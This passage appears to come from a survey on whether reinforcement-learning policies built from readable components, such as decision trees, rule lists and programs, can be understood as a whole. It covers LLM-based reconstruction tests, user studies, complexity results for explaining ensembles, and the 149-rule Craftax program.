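| 10 written by people | Same result | 95% | 84% | 80% |

The scores fall as expected, but the figures for actions are less impressive than they look, because two different policies from the same search chose the same action 73% of the time. That overlap comes largely from workers gathering resources, which takes up much of the game. With 23 useless lines added, the explanation was therefore no more useful than a random policy from the same set. Even with 95% agreement, the chance of matching 20 actions in a row is only about one in three, if the mismatches are independent.

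A rebuilt policy can also get a perfect score despite a misunderstanding of the original. One policy trained workers in a separate inner loop, so the player's resources went to workers first. The rebuilt policy put the same instruction in the main loop, where another unit could spend the resources first. The two behaved identically in the tests because the player has nothing else to spend resources on early in the game. They could behave differently once the player has a choice.

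The score also depends on which language model reads the program. Bashir and colleagues warn that a model may have more knowledge of strategy games than the people who want to learn from the policy, or less knowledge of an unfamiliar programming language. A stronger model would probably rebuild some of the programs that GPT-4 could not, which would raise their scores without making them any easier for people to understand.

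Bashir and colleagues used LINT to test only whole programs, but it could be adapted to test composition directly. One model could explain each component separately, and another could rebuild the whole policy from those explanations. If the rebuilt policy behaved differently from the original, the explanations would probably be missing something about how the components interact.

### Tests with people

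A user study can check whether people find these policies easier to follow. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, and a neural network simplified by reducing its weights to two values. For each policy, participants worked out what the agent would do in five situations, then rated how understandable and useful the policy was.

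Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. When they later saw the full network, they consistently said they would have given up on it. However, Silva and colleagues did not compare how often participants predicted the right action.

Pole-balancing policies can also be made readable with little loss in performance. Silva and colleagues trained "soft" trees by gradient descent, then converted them into ordinary trees that people could read. The conversion lowered the pole-balancing score only from 500 to 499.5, but it lowered the LunarLander score from 97.9 to −88. A study using the pole-balancing tree therefore provides little evidence about whether people could understand a policy that performs well on a harder task.

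*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a larger study, asked 50 people to infer the actions of a single decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one example, the agent takes action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is below 1.97 and feature 11 is below 20.08. A participant can follow these three comparisons without knowing what the features mean. The task therefore tests whether people can trace a tree, which is much easier than understanding why the agent acts as it does.

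Qian and colleagues also had participants rate how much they trusted the policy, as did *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). But people can trust a policy for the wrong reasons. Someone watching the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle would probably have trusted it because it played well.

Predicting most of a policy's actions is not enough to understand it either, because a person may still be wrong about the few that determine the outcome. Qian and colleagues compared two simple copies of a network trained on LunarLander. A tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states and a logistic regression model did so in 73%, but the tree earned 46% of the network's return and the logistic regression model earned 198%.

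No published study appears to test people on a policy made of several components. In the closest evidence, three volunteers repaired single Karel programs from LEAPS. To test composition, researchers could give one group a policy with named subroutines and another the same policy as one long program. Both groups would predict where the agent ends up, find a fault and make a requested change. Some subroutines should have slightly misleading names, like the `fetch_key` that circles the walls, to see whether people notice.

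### When simple models are hard to explain together

Combining simple models can also create problems for a computer. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied ensembles, which are sets of models that vote on each decision. They asked how much work a computer needs to answer five questions about a single decision:

| Question | One tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
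|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most $d$ inputs alter the decision? | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most $d$ inputs that settles the decision? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| If we fix some inputs and vary the rest, how often does the decision stay the same? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
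| What is the Shapley value of one input? | P | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The Shapley value is an input's average contribution to the decision over every order in which one could add the inputs.

Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. NP contains yes-or-no questions where a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence, such as a set of changes that alters the decision. coNP is the equivalent class for "no" answers. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", and #P problems involve counting solutions. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of the hard or complete problems in the table, and most computer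 scientists believe none exists.

Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions stay hard even when every model is below a fixed size, because there can still be many models. Reducing the number of models makes the questions easier to answer for trees, but not for linear models. Two linear models are enough to make the first two questions hard, and five are enough for the third.

With a fixed number of trees, a computer can answer four of the five questions in polynomial time. The third is already hard for one tree. The computer can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. For $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each, that makes

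$$m^k$$

combinations. Three trees with 100 leaves have a million, but ten such trees have $10^{20}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend using a few deep trees over many shallow ones. A programmer would usually do the opposite to help a human reader.

### Why calls are different from votes

The results for ensembles do not apply to most hierarchies. Every model in an ensemble contributes to every decision, whereas the high-level policy in such a hierarchy chooses one component, and only that component chooses the action. Suppose a tree with ten leaves calls a different 20-leaf tree from each leaf. Pasting the lower trees into the upper one gives a single tree with 200 leaves, and four of the five questions are easy for a single tree. If the ten lower trees voted instead, they would have about $10^{13}$ combinations of leaves.

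Pasting becomes impractical when a hierarchy is deep and its components are called from many places. Suppose a policy has six levels, each with one ten-leaf tree, and every leaf calls the tree below. The policy has only 60 leaves in total, but the pasted version has a million.

Some composed policies are closer to ensembles. Qureshi's four-legged robot and Qiu and Zhu's maze program both blend the outputs of several components at each step, so a reader has to consider all the components together. In both cases the components are neural networks. Combining neural networks doesn't make them harder to explain in this theory, because a computer can quickly merge several into one, and explaining a single network is already hard.

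The theory describes the worst case as models grow, so a small policy may still be easy to explain. For example, Hu and colleagues' scheduling programs chain several linear conditions but take only five numbers as input. The theory also covers only a single decision by a model without memory. Understanding what an agent will do over the next hundred steps is harder, even if each decision is easy to explain.

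### The 149 rules of the Craftax program

Gallego's Craftax program is a good test of whether readable parts make a readable whole, because it runs without a neural network. Its strategy has 149 ordered rules and 152 helper definitions, and the effect of each rule depends on every rule above it. If $C_i$ means that rule $i$ would produce an action, then

$$\text{rule } n \text{ acts} \iff C_n \text{ and not } C_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and not } C_{n-1}$$

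Here is a made-up example with three rules:

```
rule 1: if health < 3 and enemy_near():   retreat()
rule 2: if food < 4 and food_known():     go_to(food)
rule 3: if ladder_known():                go_to(ladder)
```

Rule 3 sends the agent to the ladder if the agent knows where the ladder is and neither of the rules above applies, but only the first condition appears in the rule's text. Raising the health threshold in rule 1 from 3 to 5 would therefore change when rule 3 takes effect without changing its text.

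With 149 rules, there are 11,026 pairs in which the higher rule could block the lower one, and the average rule has 74 others above it. Because the rules for survival and combat come first, a reader can learn what the agent does in an emergency by starting at the top and stopping early, but may have to read much more to learn when it goes down a ladder.

Determining whether a particular rule can ever act may be hard even for a computer. Suppose each condition is a series of yes-or-no tests joined by "and". The last rule can act only if some situation fails every condition above it, and determining whether such a situation exists is NP-complete. Existing solvers can often handle 149 conditions of this kind. The Craftax rules are harder to analyse because their conditions can call other code and depend on what the agent remembers.

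The parts of the program also interact in ways that the order of the rules does not show. The general-purpose machine can use 24 queries to get values from the rule program, such as how much of a material to keep in reserve, so a change in strategy can alter how a shared routine behaves. A goal shares its memory of the world with any goal that interrupts it, so what the agent records on a trip for food can affect how it explores later.

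The coding agents could read all the policy's code, but few of the changes they proposed passed testing. This is indirect evidence that reading the code was not enough to predict its long-term effects. The agents may have understood exactly what each change would do at the next step but misjudged whether it would help thousands of steps later.

### How engineers manage large programs

One could object that this standard is too strict. No engineer can simulate a whole web browser by hand, but engineers still find and fix faults in browsers by relying on descriptive names, running tests and reading one part at a time. If that is enough for ordinary software, it might be enough for a policy.

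Reading one part at a time requires reliable contracts. Klissarov and colleagues compare options with Hoare logic, a formal system for checking programs. It describes a command $C$ by

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

which means that if $P$ is true before $C$ runs, and $C$ finishes, then $Q$ is true afterwards. For an option, the initiation set corresponds to $P$, the policy to $C$ and the termination condition to $Q$. But a termination condition may be much weaker than the option's name suggests. If an option for opening a door can also give up after 50 steps, the caller can assume only that the door is open or that 50 steps have passed.

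In an ordered list of rules, every rule also has the unwritten precondition that no higher rule acts. Dividing the list into groups would make these dependencies easier to manage, but only if the groups did not also interact through shared memory. If 150 rules were divided into ten groups of 15 and only one group were active at a time, there would be 1,050 pairs of rules within groups and 45 pairs of groups to consider, about a tenth of the 11,175 pairs in the undivided list.

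Gallego's goal compiler shows that some local changes are possible. For each new task, it adds one control rule and some helper definitions to the existing strategy. The new rule always goes in the same place, below the rules for survival and safety, so whoever writes it can leave immediate dangers to those rules and concentrate on the task.

Component names are useful only if they stay accurate, and the name of Andre and Russell's `Nav` routine became inaccurate. If training or a coding agent keeps changing the components, somebody has to keep checking that the names still fit.

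Tests need a known right answer. Gallego's coding agents had one when they split the Craftax program in two, because they could compare every action with the earlier program's. They also filled the program's temporary memory with junk values before the test to expose any code that accidentally depended on leftover data, a fault that someone reading one rule at a time could easily miss. A new strategy has no earlier program to provide the right action at each step. The developer can test whether the agent succeeds, but that does not show whether each component behaves as a reader would expect.

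Ordinary software is also an imperfect guide to whether a policy can be understood. Bashir and colleagues cite research from 2021 that found no effective measure of how understandable a piece of code is. Engineers can often ask a colleague why a line is there, but a program found by random search has no author to ask. A coding agent can offer an explanation, but someone still has to check it.

The comparison with engineering is fairly convincing when the aim is to trace a known failure or change one behaviour, as long as contracts are accurate and hidden interactions are rare. It is less convincing for Filan's aim of finding bad behaviour before deployment, because harmful behaviour may come from a combination of parts that each look harmless and that nobody thought to test together.

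### Where the opaque part remains

Most composed policies also contain a part that nobody can read. In HIPO, this is the network that selects the next program. In *Program Machine Policy* (2023), it is the learned transition function that connects the readable programs. Other approaches have a readable high-level policy but unreadable components. *The Logical Options Framework* (2021) represents the task as a state machine and learns the options separately, so a person can read the order of the subtasks but may not be able to tell how the agent carries out each one.

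A policy with no opaque part still needs a trustworthy source of inputs. The Craftax program and SCoBots get theirs directly from the game, but outside a simulator both would probably need a vision model. A scheduling program may not need one, because a factory can often record directly which machines are free.

| Opaque part while the policy runs | Examples | What a person can read | What a person cannot tell from the text |
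|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | HPRL, HIPO, *Program Machine Policy*, Wabartha and Pineau's linear formulas | Each program or formula | Why a particular one runs now |
| Perception | Qian and colleagues' tree for Ms. Pac-Man, ReSkill, SCoBots with a learned vision model | The rules that use the symbols | Whether the symbols are correct, or in some cases what they mean |
| Primitives | Policy sketches, DiRL, Neary and colleagues' labyrinth, Qiu and Zhu's maze program | The order of the subtasks, or how the policy mixes its primitives | How a primitive does its job and when it will fail |
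| Perception and primitives | HarnessPAI | When the program calls for a grasp and how it checks the result | Whether the robot sees the object correctly and how it grasps it |
| None | NDPS racing programs, parking state machines, hill-climbed Karel programs, Hu and colleagues' scheduling programs, Gallego's Craftax program | The whole policy | What a long program will do over many steps |
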